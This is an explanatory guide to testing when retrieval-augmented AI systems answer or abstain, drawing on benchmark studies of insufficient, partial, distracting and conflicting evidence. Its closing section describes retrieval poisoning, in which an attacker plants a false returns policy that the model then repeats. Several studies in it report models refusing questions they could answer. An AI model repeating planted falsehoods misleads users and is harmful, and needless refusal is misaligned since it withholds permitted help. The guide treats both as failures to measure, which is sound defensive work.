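*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives testers a way to measure whether retrieved text is adequate. A question has sufficient context if the text supports some plausible answer to it. This definition doesn't depend on the right answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. False text can therefore be sufficient. A page with last year's 14-day limit counts as sufficient, although 14 days is now wrong. Text is insufficient if it has only part of the necessary information, or if it contradicts itself and gives no way to resolve the contradiction.

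Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the questions in bulk, following a prompt to break each one into smaller questions, check them against the text and give a verdict. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for searching the text for the reference answer. With so few examples, Gemini's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

The same 115 examples, with the human labels, show how five models behaved. These rates come from the study's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

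| Model | Coverage, sufficient context | Selective risk, sufficient context | Coverage, insufficient context | Selective risk, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 15% | 50% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% | 38% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 4% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95% | 18% | 27% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 26% | 44% | 78% |

All five abstained more when the context was insufficient, but not nearly enough. Suppose 90% of questions have sufficient context at calibration, but only 60% do after someone deletes some pages. At Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates, selective risk would rise from 18% to 31%, while coverage would fall only from 94% to 79%.

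On three larger benchmarks, the bigger models mostly answered well when the context was sufficient. Gemma often failed even then, so better retrieval alone wouldn't fix a model like it. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Gemma got 23% of the questions with sufficient context right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered between 33% and 61% of the questions without sufficient context correctly on the three benchmarks. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but some right answers remained after they excluded questions that a model could answer without documents. A model has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. A passage may also supply the one fact that the model lacked, or make clear which meaning of an ambiguous question is likely. In some cases, the rater made a mistake.

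A rule that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would discard these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small logistic regression to predict errors from the model's own confidence and a yes-or-no sufficiency label from a cheaper rater, and applied a threshold to its output to decide when to abstain. At the same coverage, accuracy among answered questions improved by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, when it answered about 70% of questions, and by more than 10 points for Gemma at low coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the regression gave the label no weight and accuracy did not improve.

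The combined score would be a new confidence signal, so the laptop company would need a new threshold for it. The company should also certify the threshold on questions it didn't use to train the regression, or the certificate will overstate the system's reliability.

These models date from 2024, but newer studies have found parts of the same pattern. In *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), DeepSeek gave a concrete answer in more than half of 203 cases where an agent's stored history was insufficient, and some of those answers matched the reference. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the increase was statistically clear for only those two models. However, models may respond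 differently when a document is missing instead of an answer option.

### Hold the question fixed

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no documents and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure covers a whole dataset, but the second covers only the questions whose documents were insufficient, and those may be harder. To measure the effect of the evidence, a tester has to ask the same question with different evidence.

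*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build four versions of the evidence. The first contains unrelated or weakly related text, and the second contains related text that lacks a necessary fact. The third has just enough to answer, and the fourth adds redundant or harmless text to the third. A good system abstains on the first two and answers on the last two. *SURE-RAG* (2026) builds a similar set from HotpotQA questions, with full, partial, irrelevant and deceptively similar evidence.

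*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. The claim requires three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France. A tester would start with all three, remove the one about Alder's location, then the one about Mira's birthplace, and finally replace everything with unrelated text. To test coarse evidence, she could keep all the passages but change "Alder" to "a city in Europe".

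The tester has to check that no other passage gives away the missing fact, and that the remaining text is sufficient when it should be. She should also keep the number of passages the same, or the model might react to a shorter prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), for example, uses five passages in each of its four conditions, including the one with missing evidence. The tester should also run every question with no documents, to see which ones the model can already answer.

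Editing the prompt tests only the model, so to test the whole system she has to delete the page from the collection and let the retriever find another passage in its place, which may be a convincing distractor. She should then save the text that reached the model, since the system can abstain for reasons other than missing evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their fact-checker wrongly marked "not enough information". The model had complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's checking rules overturned.

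### When the text gives only the broader category

A page may say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asks which form of hyperlipidemia it treats. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied this problem with 856 questions about drugs and diseases. Each question offered five diseases and "Not enough information to tell" as options. The pages named the exact disease, named only its broader category, or mentioned neither. The main analysis used the 481 questions in which all the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one, so that knowing the category wouldn't rule them out.

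With pages that gave only the category, the models abstained much less than with pages that gave neither:

| Model | Abstention, neither on the page | Abstention, only the category | Same question, answer's sentences deleted | Same question, answer replaced by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 56.2% | 40.8% |

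Many of the additional answers were wrong. Qwen answered 2.5% of all questions wrongly when the page had neither the disease nor its category, and 18.1% when it had the category. Selective risk rose from 15% to 41% for Qwen, from 44% to 55% for OLMo and from 40% to 47% for Granite.

However, the first two columns cover different questions. Even without a page, Qwen abstained on 59.4% of the questions in the first column and 32.1% of those in the second. Adding the page raised abstention by about the same amount in both groups (24.4 and 23.3 points), so the comparison gives no evidence that the category affected Qwen. After subtracting the no-page rates, OLMo still showed a drop of 22.1 points and Granite a drop of 18.2.

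The last two columns are better evidence because they use the same questions. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose pages named the disease and made two versions of each page. One deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and the other replaced its name with its category. All three models, including Qwen, abstained less often when the page gave the category than when the sentences were deleted.

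Whether partial evidence is worse than none depends on how many of the extra answers are wrong and on the costs of errors and abstentions. Replacing the name instead of deleting the sentences cut abstention by an average of 17.4 points across the three models. Right answers rose by 12.3 points and wrong ones by 5.1, so about 29% of the net increase in answers was wrong. At €50 per error and €10 per abstention, the laptop company would save €174 on abstentions but lose €255 on errors for every 100 questions. If an error cost €30, replacing the name would save money overall.

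This test probably makes the category look more useful than it is, because some of the 130 questions had wrong options from other categories, which the model could rule out. On the original 481 questions, after the adjustment for differences without a page, more than half of the extra answers were wrong (7.7 of 13.8 points). Rayeed and colleagues also asked the models 900 questions about which species eat, parasitise or pollinate others. When pages named only a genus or family, 72–78% of the models' answers were wrong, close to the 80% expected from guessing among five options.

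A category makes a question seem answerable without showing which member of the category is correct. The effect was stronger for categories with 20 or fewer members than for larger ones, where it was no longer statistically clear. In one case, OLMo chose the right disease for lovastatin without a page, but switched to a related disease when given a page stating that the drug treats hyperlipidemia.

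A confidence threshold offers little protection when a page gives only the disease's category. AUROC was 0.59–0.72 on such pages, compared with 0.73–0.87 on pages that named the disease. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen had an average confidence of 0.99 in its wrong answers on category-only pages, so almost any threshold would let most of them through. It was also no more accurate than the 7-billion version when it answered from these pages. An instruction to abstain when a page gave only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease.

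The multiple-choice format forces a choice that may not arise in real use. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a page about its category, but 17.5–45% of the answers named the category. An answer such as "hyperlipidemia" is true and could be useful if the system adds that the page doesn't specify the type.

A system can also search again for missing evidence. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient, identifies what is missing and runs a new search for it. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Such a system still has to abstain when the missing page doesn't exist, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often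 it would.

### Train on incomplete evidence

Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to abstain by changing 20% of its training answers to "I don't know". But on MuSiQue, abstention fell from 11.8% to about 2% and wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%, even when the changed examples had insufficient context.

Sato and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,400 questions, each with all four versions of the evidence. Their method compares the log-probability of the answer with that of an abstention marker. It pushes the difference below zero while a fact is missing and above zero once the evidence is sufficient, with an additional penalty if the difference drops when redundant text arrives. They compared it with three other ways of training on the same questions:

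| Training | Abstains before evidence is sufficient | Answers at first sufficient version | Switches at the right version | Unsupported answers on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 9.5% |
| Abstention marker, without the boundary penalties | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 10.1% |
| R-Tuning style | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 16.3% |
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77.8% |

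Training on incomplete examples clearly helps, since every method that used them produced far fewer unsupported answers than training on answers alone. The case for the boundary penalties is weak. They improved the switch by 2.6 points, but the model answered less often when the evidence was just sufficient and was less stable when more text was added.

The new method's gain was smaller still on the held-out test, at 0.6 points overall. The questions in this test, which Sato and colleagues call external, come from the same three benchmarks as the training data, so the result provides no evidence about a new domain. On one of the three benchmarks, the new method did worse (18.0% unsupported answers against 16.7%). Because the study used one training run and an automatic grader, the overall gain doesn't establish an advantage even on familiar kinds of question.

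### When the documents answer part of the question

An employee may ask how long she has to return a laptop, who pays for shipping and whether she will get a replacement. If the documents answer only the first two questions, a model that abstains entirely withholds two answers it could have given. A test that rewards only abstention would miss this failure, as *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) points out for systems whose access permissions hide some documents. Rewarding only answer quality would encourage the model to hide the fact that evidence is missing.

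*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot with 30 cases, which combined five three-part questions with six selections of reference material. Each model answered every case five times, and each part was scored separately. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. With an added sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and identify any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama also began withholding 7% of the answers that the material did support.

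The models still made a subtler error, which was to claim more than the material supported. The material might state that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, and the model would answer that the required score is 6.5. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, this error appeared in 2% of the supported parts for Haiku and 8% for Llama. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 grading the same responses, the rates were 17% and 19%, and Haiku no longer led Llama overall in the test without the added sentence. The pilot had only five underlying questions, all written by one person, so it shows that a simple instruction can work, but not how reliably it would work elsewhere.

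### Six kinds of flawed evidence

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of problems by altering questions and passages that models had handled correctly. A language model made the changes, such as removing a necessary fact, introducing an ambiguity or a contradiction, or asking about a company's nonexistent "Mars division". It might also ask for a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries, or for an opinion when the text gives only facts. The benchmark used 176 specific ways of making these changes, at three levels of severity. At the lowest level the tested model should still answer, which catches models that refuse too readily. At the other two it should refuse and give the right reason.

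Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%, on 1,600 items with a single document. On 1,506 items with several documents, its accuracy was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Missing information was the easiest problem to identify, and a mismatch in the level of detail was the hardest. Models often labelled other problems as missing information.

These scores count a refusal with the wrong reason as a failure, so the models didn't necessarily answer the flawed questions they failed. On single documents, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that required it, but it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. A deployer should therefore count failures to refuse separately from refusals with the wrong reason. Failures to refuse became much more common with several documents,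 so wrong reasons don't fully explain the drop in scores. Each set comes from only 100 original questions, so its items are less independent than their number suggests.

### Decide whether a remembered answer counts

A model may know from training that Paris is the capital of France even if none of the retrieved passages mention it. Joren and colleagues would count "Paris" as correct because it matches the reference answer, while Mohammadi would count it as an unsupported claim. Both choices are reasonable, but they can rank the same models differently.

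In Joren and colleagues' set of 115 examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 80. If only false answers count as errors, GPT-4o got 16 wrong, for a selective risk of 20%, and Claude got 21 wrong, for 26%. If every answer given without sufficient context counts as an error, GPT-4o has 28 errors (35%) and Claude has 26 (32.5%), so Claude has the lower risk. The differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance, but changing the standard nearly doubled GPT-4o's risk even though its answers stayed the same.

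It makes sense to judge answers by whether they are true if users only need a right answer and the subject is general knowledge. A system that refused to name the capital of France because a search failed would be less useful. Whether the documents support the answer matters more if users have to check the source, or if the right answer can change after training. A right answer from memory gives users no source to check, and the same system may give a wrong one just as fluently.

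Before she labels the calibration set, the deployer has to decide whether an error means a false answer or an unsupported one, because the certificate limits only what she has counted as an error. A threshold certified for at most 10% false answers may release many more unsupported ones. If she records separately whether each answer is true and whether the documents support it, she can calculate both rates from the same test. The run without documents shows which right answers the model could have given from memory. For the laptop question, she should require support, because a model that answers "30 days" after the warranty page has been removed may have guessed a common return period, and it could give the same answer after the company changes its policy.

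## Test with distracting and contradictory documents

Suppose the laptop company restores the warranty page. The retriever finds it again but also has to fill four other places in the prompt. It may add two pages about returning phones, an article on battery care, and last year's policy with the 14-day limit. Ordinary document collections contain pages like these without anyone planting them, and they can change both the system's answers and its confidence.

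Unhelpful text can make a model refuse questions it could have answered from memory, yet also make it more confident in the answers it still gives.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured the first effect. They asked models short factual questions many times without documents, to find out which answers each model knew. Then they put ten passages in the prompt. The unhelpful passages were distractors, although the paper calls them irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B gave these results:

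| Passages in the prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Known questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 59% | 0% |
| Ten distractors | 64% | 83% | 36% |
| One with the answer, nine distractors | 100% | 14% | 0% |

With ten distractors, the model answered fewer questions and got more of those answers wrong. It knew the answers to about half of all the questions and about half of the ones it refused, so its choice of which to refuse was no better than random.

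Training the model to abstain can make this worse. After R-Tuning, Qwen refused 68% of the questions it knew when all ten passages were distractors. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with distractors in its training prompts, which refused 27% of the known questions. The share of all questions it answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 29% to 62%. But when one passage did contain the answer, this version refused 17% of the known questions, while the model without abstention training refused none. Versions trained with a useful passage in every prompt stopped refusing altogether, even when they didn't know the answer.

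Another remedy is to run the model without documents first. If the model is confident, the system uses that answer; otherwise, it applies the usual abstention threshold. With ten distractors, the untrained model refused 28% of the questions it knew, down from 77% with the threshold alone. The test covered only prompts in which every passage was useless, so it gives little evidence of how much harm ignoring a useful passage would do.

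### Gaining confidence from unhelpful text

Irrelevant documents can lower a model's apparent uncertainty almost as much as useful ones, even when the uncertainty measure works reasonably well without documents. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two 7-billion-parameter models, with and without documents. For Mistral on PopQA, an uncertainty score based on differences between the sampled answers fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with irrelevant documents and 0.03 with a document that contained the answer.

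The effect was smaller for Llama 2. Its predictive entropy, a measure based on token probabilities, fell from 1.29 to 1.11 with irrelevant documents, but rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, on questions where the answer stayed the same. The overall fall must therefore have come from questions where the irrelevant text changed the answer. Some of the changed answers may have been refusals, which Zhou and colleagues say earlier work on uncertainty overlooked. If a model refuses in all ten samples, its answers agree perfectly and an agreement score would show high confidence, which would partly reconcile the two effects.

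Stated confidence has a similar problem. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets. When given three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, each model had an average calibration error between 0.41 and 0.58. To find the cause, they gave two of the models a passage with the right answer and then added two more passages of a single kind.

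Adding distractors or unrelated text raised average confidence and worsened ranking. Unrelated text worsened ranking more, lowering AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7% in the two models, compared with 4.6% and 10.7% for distractors. Calibration error rose most, by 31.6% and 35.1%, when the additions supported a wrong answer. (The paper uses the percent sign for both relative changes and percentage points, and it is unclear which applies here.) In that case, the models picked one answer, and their average confidence stayed close to its level with the right passage alone.

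Zhou and colleagues found that one useful passage, even among nineteen distractors, greatly improved calibration compared with providing no documents. *NOVA* instead compares a prompt that mixes useful and distracting passages with the useful passage alone, so both results can hold. For the laptop question, the warranty page with four distractors may be much better than no documents and still worse than the warranty page by itself.

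### How uncertainty should change when documents arrive

Soudani and colleagues set out five requirements, which they call axioms, for any score that measures a model's uncertainty. Each compares the score before and after documents enter the prompt:

| Axiom | Answer after adding documents | What the documents support | Uncertainty should | What the scores did on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | The answer | Fall | Fell |
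| 2 | Unchanged | A different answer | Rise | Mostly fell |
| 3 | Changed | The new answer, against the old | Fall | Fell |
| 4 | Changed | The old answer, against the new | Rise | Mostly fell |
| 5 | Unchanged | Nothing either way | Stay about the same | Varied |

None of the seven scores tested, which included predictive entropy, semantic entropy and three measures of similarity between sampled answers, reliably satisfied axioms 2 and 4. For Llama 2 on PopQA, for example, semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55 when the model kept an answer that it should have doubted. On axiom 5, only the two scores that give more weight to meaningful words came close with Llama 2, and only on some question sets. All seven passed with Mistral on PopQA, but not on the other two sets. The scores' success on axioms 1 and 3 means less, because a score that fell whenever the prompt grew longer would pass both.

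The main test's weakness is that it treats a wrong answer as contradicted by the documents even if the retrieved text never mentions the subject. A second test, which used a classifier to judge whether the text contradicted the answer, gave much the same result.

Soudani and colleagues then adjusted the scores by multiplying each by a number that depends mainly on whether the documents support the answer. With their preferred settings, the multiplier is 0.20 for an unchanged answer with full support and 1.15 for an unchanged answer with none. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. It did little for axiom 2 on those sets, where only about a third of cases passed before or after. This is because a 15% increase can't restore a score if adding documents has halved it.

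The axioms also assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. If the laptop system retrieves only last year's policy and answers "14 days", axiom 1 requires its uncertainty to fall, so a score that satisfied all five axioms would still be wrong about that answer.

### Fall back on memory

*NOVA* proposes three rules for a model's stated confidence. Unrelated passages should not change the answer or the confidence. If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory. If some passages support a wrong answer, it should also answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without documents, because it can't tell which passage is true.

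To train this behaviour, the researchers had each model judge the passages, apply the rules, answer and state its confidence. They sampled 16 responses per question, discarded those that misjudged the passages, and kept the response whose confidence best matched its correctness. This left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning. Across the four models, average calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Training on the same answers and confidence values without the reasoning left the average calibration error at 0.41, so the judgements about passages seem to matter. An error of 0.30 is still large, since a model could have it while averaging 90% confidence and being right 60% of the time.

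The rule about conflicts is risky because the model's memory may be out of date. Developers often add retrieval because the facts have changed since training, or because the model never saw them. Suppose the prompt contains both the 14-day and the 30-day policy, and the model learned the old limit from a public web page during training. Falling back on memory would then select the old limit. The rule does less harm if the model has never seen the policy and has low confidence without documents, because the system would then abstain. But the earlier tests of confidence without documents give little reason to expect that it will be low in such cases.

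The experiments also favour the model's memory, because they use general-knowledge questions and false passages that a language model wrote to contradict the reference answer. Memory is a sensible tie-breaker for such questions, but a date or version number would be better for company policies.

### How often search results conflict

Deployers need to know whether conflicts between documents are common enough to test separately. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) retrieved up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous. Annotators marked a conflict if individual results led to different answers. About 25% of the questions had conflicts, and about 10% had three or more answers. Nearly 40% of questions beginning with "how" had conflicts, compared with about 20% of those beginning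 with "who".

The 25% estimate includes any difference between answers, not just outright contradictions. A passage that seems to answer the question but is really about something else can count. Only one annotator labelled each question. When one of the researchers checked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The rate in a company's collection could be much higher or lower, depending on how many old versions of documents it keeps.

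When the annotators had to choose an answer, they most often chose the one with the most support. They also considered the source and their own common sense, and less often the date. Counting pages is a poor rule for the laptop question, because three copies of last year's policy would outnumber the current one. It would also often be indecisive on the web, where only 29% of the conflicts had an answer supported by at least half the results.

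### Reverse the order of the documents

If two documents disagree, their order shouldn't decide the answer. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each came with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered, and the probability of the chosen word served as the confidence signal. The averages were:

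| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

Swapping the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. If the correct page comes first in half of the cases, average accuracy is 77%, lower than with no documents.

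Confidence differed by only about one percentage point between the two orders, so it gave little indication of the problem. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, for example, Qwen3-8B answered yes with the correct page first and no with the incorrect page first, and its confidence rounded to 100% both times.

Average accuracy can hide these reversals. Qwen3.5-9B changed 11.4% of its answers between the two orders, but its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points because reversals in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. A gap that small could be due to chance. Testers should therefore compare the answers question by question.

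She could also use the test to decide when the system should abstain, by running every question in both orders and abstaining if the answers differ. Based on the study's averages, the system would answer 81% of the questions and get 17% of those wrong, compared with 23% if it answered every question using one order chosen at random. That's an improvement for twice the computation, but it misses the questions that the models get wrong in both orders, about 14% of the total.

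Han and colleagues tried a different signal. They trained a small classifier to predict which answers would be both confident and wrong, using the model's uncertainty and numerical representations of the question and the pages. Their conflict-aware score averages the model's confidence with the negative of the predicted risk. When the incorrect page came first, using this score instead of confidence alone raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the system answered about 75% of questions, by 10.4 points at 50%, and by 14.4 points at 25%.

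These gains were measured under favourable conditions. Each arrangement of documents had its own classifier, trained on labelled answers from that arrangement, but in live use it isn't known whether the wrong page came first. The held-out test had 184 questions per model, so 25% coverage means about 46 answers. A version trained on drops in confidence, instead of labels for right and wrong answers, was worse at separating errors from correct answers than confidence was (AUROC 0.58 against 0.65). The classifier seems to need training examples of the errors it will have to detect, like the probes that failed on new datasets.

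### Mix ambiguity, false statements and noise

Documents can also disagree because a question has more than one right answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test that combines such questions with false and useless documents. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor, and a third gives 1998, which is false. A good response includes both correct years and leaves out the false one.

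The test has 500 questions, which average 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. On average, 3.8 of the documents support a valid answer, and the rest are false or useless. The researchers made the false ones by replacing the right answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | One agent per document |
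|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The last column shows the researchers' own method. A separate copy of the model reads each document and proposes an answer, and another copy summarises the proposals. The copies that read the documents can then revise their answers, over up to three rounds. This stops an answer found in many documents from displacing one found in fewer. In a separate test with two valid answers and no false documents, supporting one answer with three documents and the other with one lowered the ordinary prompt's score by up to 8%. Adding up to three false documents lowered it by 46%.

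A response fails if it leaves out one valid answer, so with a score of 34.4%, the other 65.6% of responses may not all contain false answers. The scoring has a more serious problem for studying abstention. If one document gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1998, the text may offer no way to tell which is true. Under the stated rule, a response that gave 1963 and added that one source has 1998 would fail, and so would a refusal. Wang and colleagues are therefore partly testing whether the model already knows the answer.

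### Measure the disagreement

A single confidence score can be low because the documents contain nothing useful or because they contain two strong and incompatible answers. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) separates these cases. A small model reads each retrieved passage and assigns points of evidence to each candidate answer. The system calculates its belief in each candidate by dividing that candidate's points by the total points plus the number of candidates. Uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of these beliefs.

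Suppose there are two candidates, 30 days and 14 days. The current policy gets 8 points for 30 days, so its belief in 30 days is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. Last year's policy gets 8 points for 14 days, with the same result in the other direction. The system combines them as follows:

- The conflict is the product of the incompatible beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- The support that survives for each answer is one page's belief times the other's uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
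- The shared uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

These add up to 1 (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04). The classical rule for combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which would leave an uncertainty of only 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. Hossain and colleagues instead move 60% of the conflict into uncertainty, giving 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, reports the disagreement from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains at 0.65 or above. At 0.42, it would tell the employee that the two pages disagree.

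Under these settings, a conflict between two equally strong sources can never make the system abstain, because their combined uncertainty approaches 0.60 as the evidence gets stronger. The system abstains mainly when the passages contain little evidence for any answer, which is a reasonable use of abstention.

A third page exposes a flaw. The rule combines passages one at a time, and the order matters:

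| Pages, in order | Uncertainty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 30 days | 0.04 | Answers "30 days" |
| 30 days, 14 days | 0.42 | Reports the disagreement |
| 30 days, 14 days, 30 days | 0.22 | Answers "30 days" |
| 30 days, 30 days, 14 days | 0.47 | Reports the disagreement |

The last two rows contain the same three pages. The method also treats a copy as independent evidence. If the third row had two copies of the old policy and one of the new, the system would answer "14 days" without mentioning a conflict.

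In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored the evidence and a 70-billion-parameter one wrote the replies. On questions with unreliable or contradictory documents, 34.8% of replies contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks retrieval quality. Replies openly described 51.2% of the conflicts, up from 35.2%, but abstention also rose, from 25.1% to 39.2%. If the abstentions contained no such claims, the error rate among the remaining replies was 57%, against 60% for Corrective RAG, and most of the improvement would come from answering less often.

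Some of the paper's printed results need careful reading. It reports an F1 score of 71.5 for refusals, but its precision of 72.5% and recall of 68.3% give about 70.3. Averaging over the three runs can't explain the gap, because the average of the F1 scores can't exceed the F1 of the averages. In a comparison of thresholds, the setting with the most abstention also had the most false claims, although more abstention would be expected to reduce them.

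*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to conflicts between documents and memory. It adds two components to the model, one that uses only the question and one that also uses the documents. Each estimates whether the documents support an answer. If the first assigns a belief of 0.8 to "supported" and the second assigns 0.8 to "unsupported", the conflict is again 0.64. Training gives more weight to examples with more conflict, unless the second component is uncertain.

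This score doesn't compare the answers themselves. If the model's answer from memory is 14 days and the page gives 30, both components could output "supported", and the measured conflict would be low. Training also rewards answering from memory when the documents are useless, so the objection about outdated memory applies here too.

With Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the answers were right, compared with 54% for an earlier training method without a conflict score. The model also declined 76% of the questions that it couldn't answer from memory or the documents, compared with 60% for the earlier method. However, about half of its abstentions were on questions that it should have answered. With Qwen3-8B, answers were again more accurate (53% against 41%), but the model declined fewer of the unanswerable questions (41% against 48%). The study's figures for a plain threshold on token probability don't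 fit its own definitions, so it's unclear whether the extra training beats a threshold. Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen on news events from 2010 to 2025, some with altered documents, and the new method's F1 score for answers was roughly double the earlier one's.

### Abstain or report both answers

How a system should respond to conflicting answers depends on why they conflict. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all hold under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, since the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. The system should give both answers and say which place each refers to, because abstaining would withhold two correct answers. A question about how to organise a desk has many compatible answers, so a system that treated them as a conflict would abstain for no reason.

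The laptop question has one interpretation and one current answer. If the old page has a date or a notice that a new policy has replaced it, the system should answer "30 days" and cite the current page. If nothing distinguishes the two pages, the system must either report both limits or pass the question to staff.

The costs from Chow's rule can help with that choice. Passing the question on costs €10, and a mistake costs €50. Suppose an employee who sees both limits spends €4 worth of time finding out which one applies. Reporting both is cheaper than passing the question on if 4 + 50 × (the chance that she picks the wrong one) is less than 10, so she has to be right more than 88% of the time. That's plausible if the reply links to both pages and shows their dates. It's much less plausible for a patient comparing two medical web pages, so in that case the system should abstain or refer the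 question to someone qualified.

A reply with two answers also complicates the error count. Hossain and colleagues count it as a refusal, while RAMDocs counts it as a failure if either answer is false. If the deployer counted it as correct whenever one of the answers was right, the system could lower its measured selective risk by listing every figure it found. She should record these replies as a separate outcome with their own penalty, and exclude them from coverage when she certifies the threshold. She also has to check how often they appear when the documents agree, because a measure that covers only real conflicts would give a perfect score to a system that always reports a disagreement.

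## Test with planted false documents

Last year's returns policy reached the laptop system's prompt by accident. An attacker could deliberately get a false policy into the prompt by adding a page that gives employees 90 days to return a faulty laptop. If that page pushes the real policy out of the five places in the prompt, the model has nothing to compare the false one with, and the evidence looks complete.

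### The two conditions for an attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) describes an attacker who picks a target question and a false answer to it. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia, publishing a web page or working inside the company, but can't alter the model, the retriever or the user's question. A planted text works only if the retriever places it in the prompt and the model then gives the false answer.

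The attack's chance of success is the rate at which the retriever returns the planted page multiplied by the rate at which the model then repeats its false claim. If the retriever returns the page for 80% of questions about laptop returns, and the model repeats its figure in 60% of those cases, the attack works for 48% of the questions. A deployer who measures the two rates separately can tell whether the search or the model needs more work.

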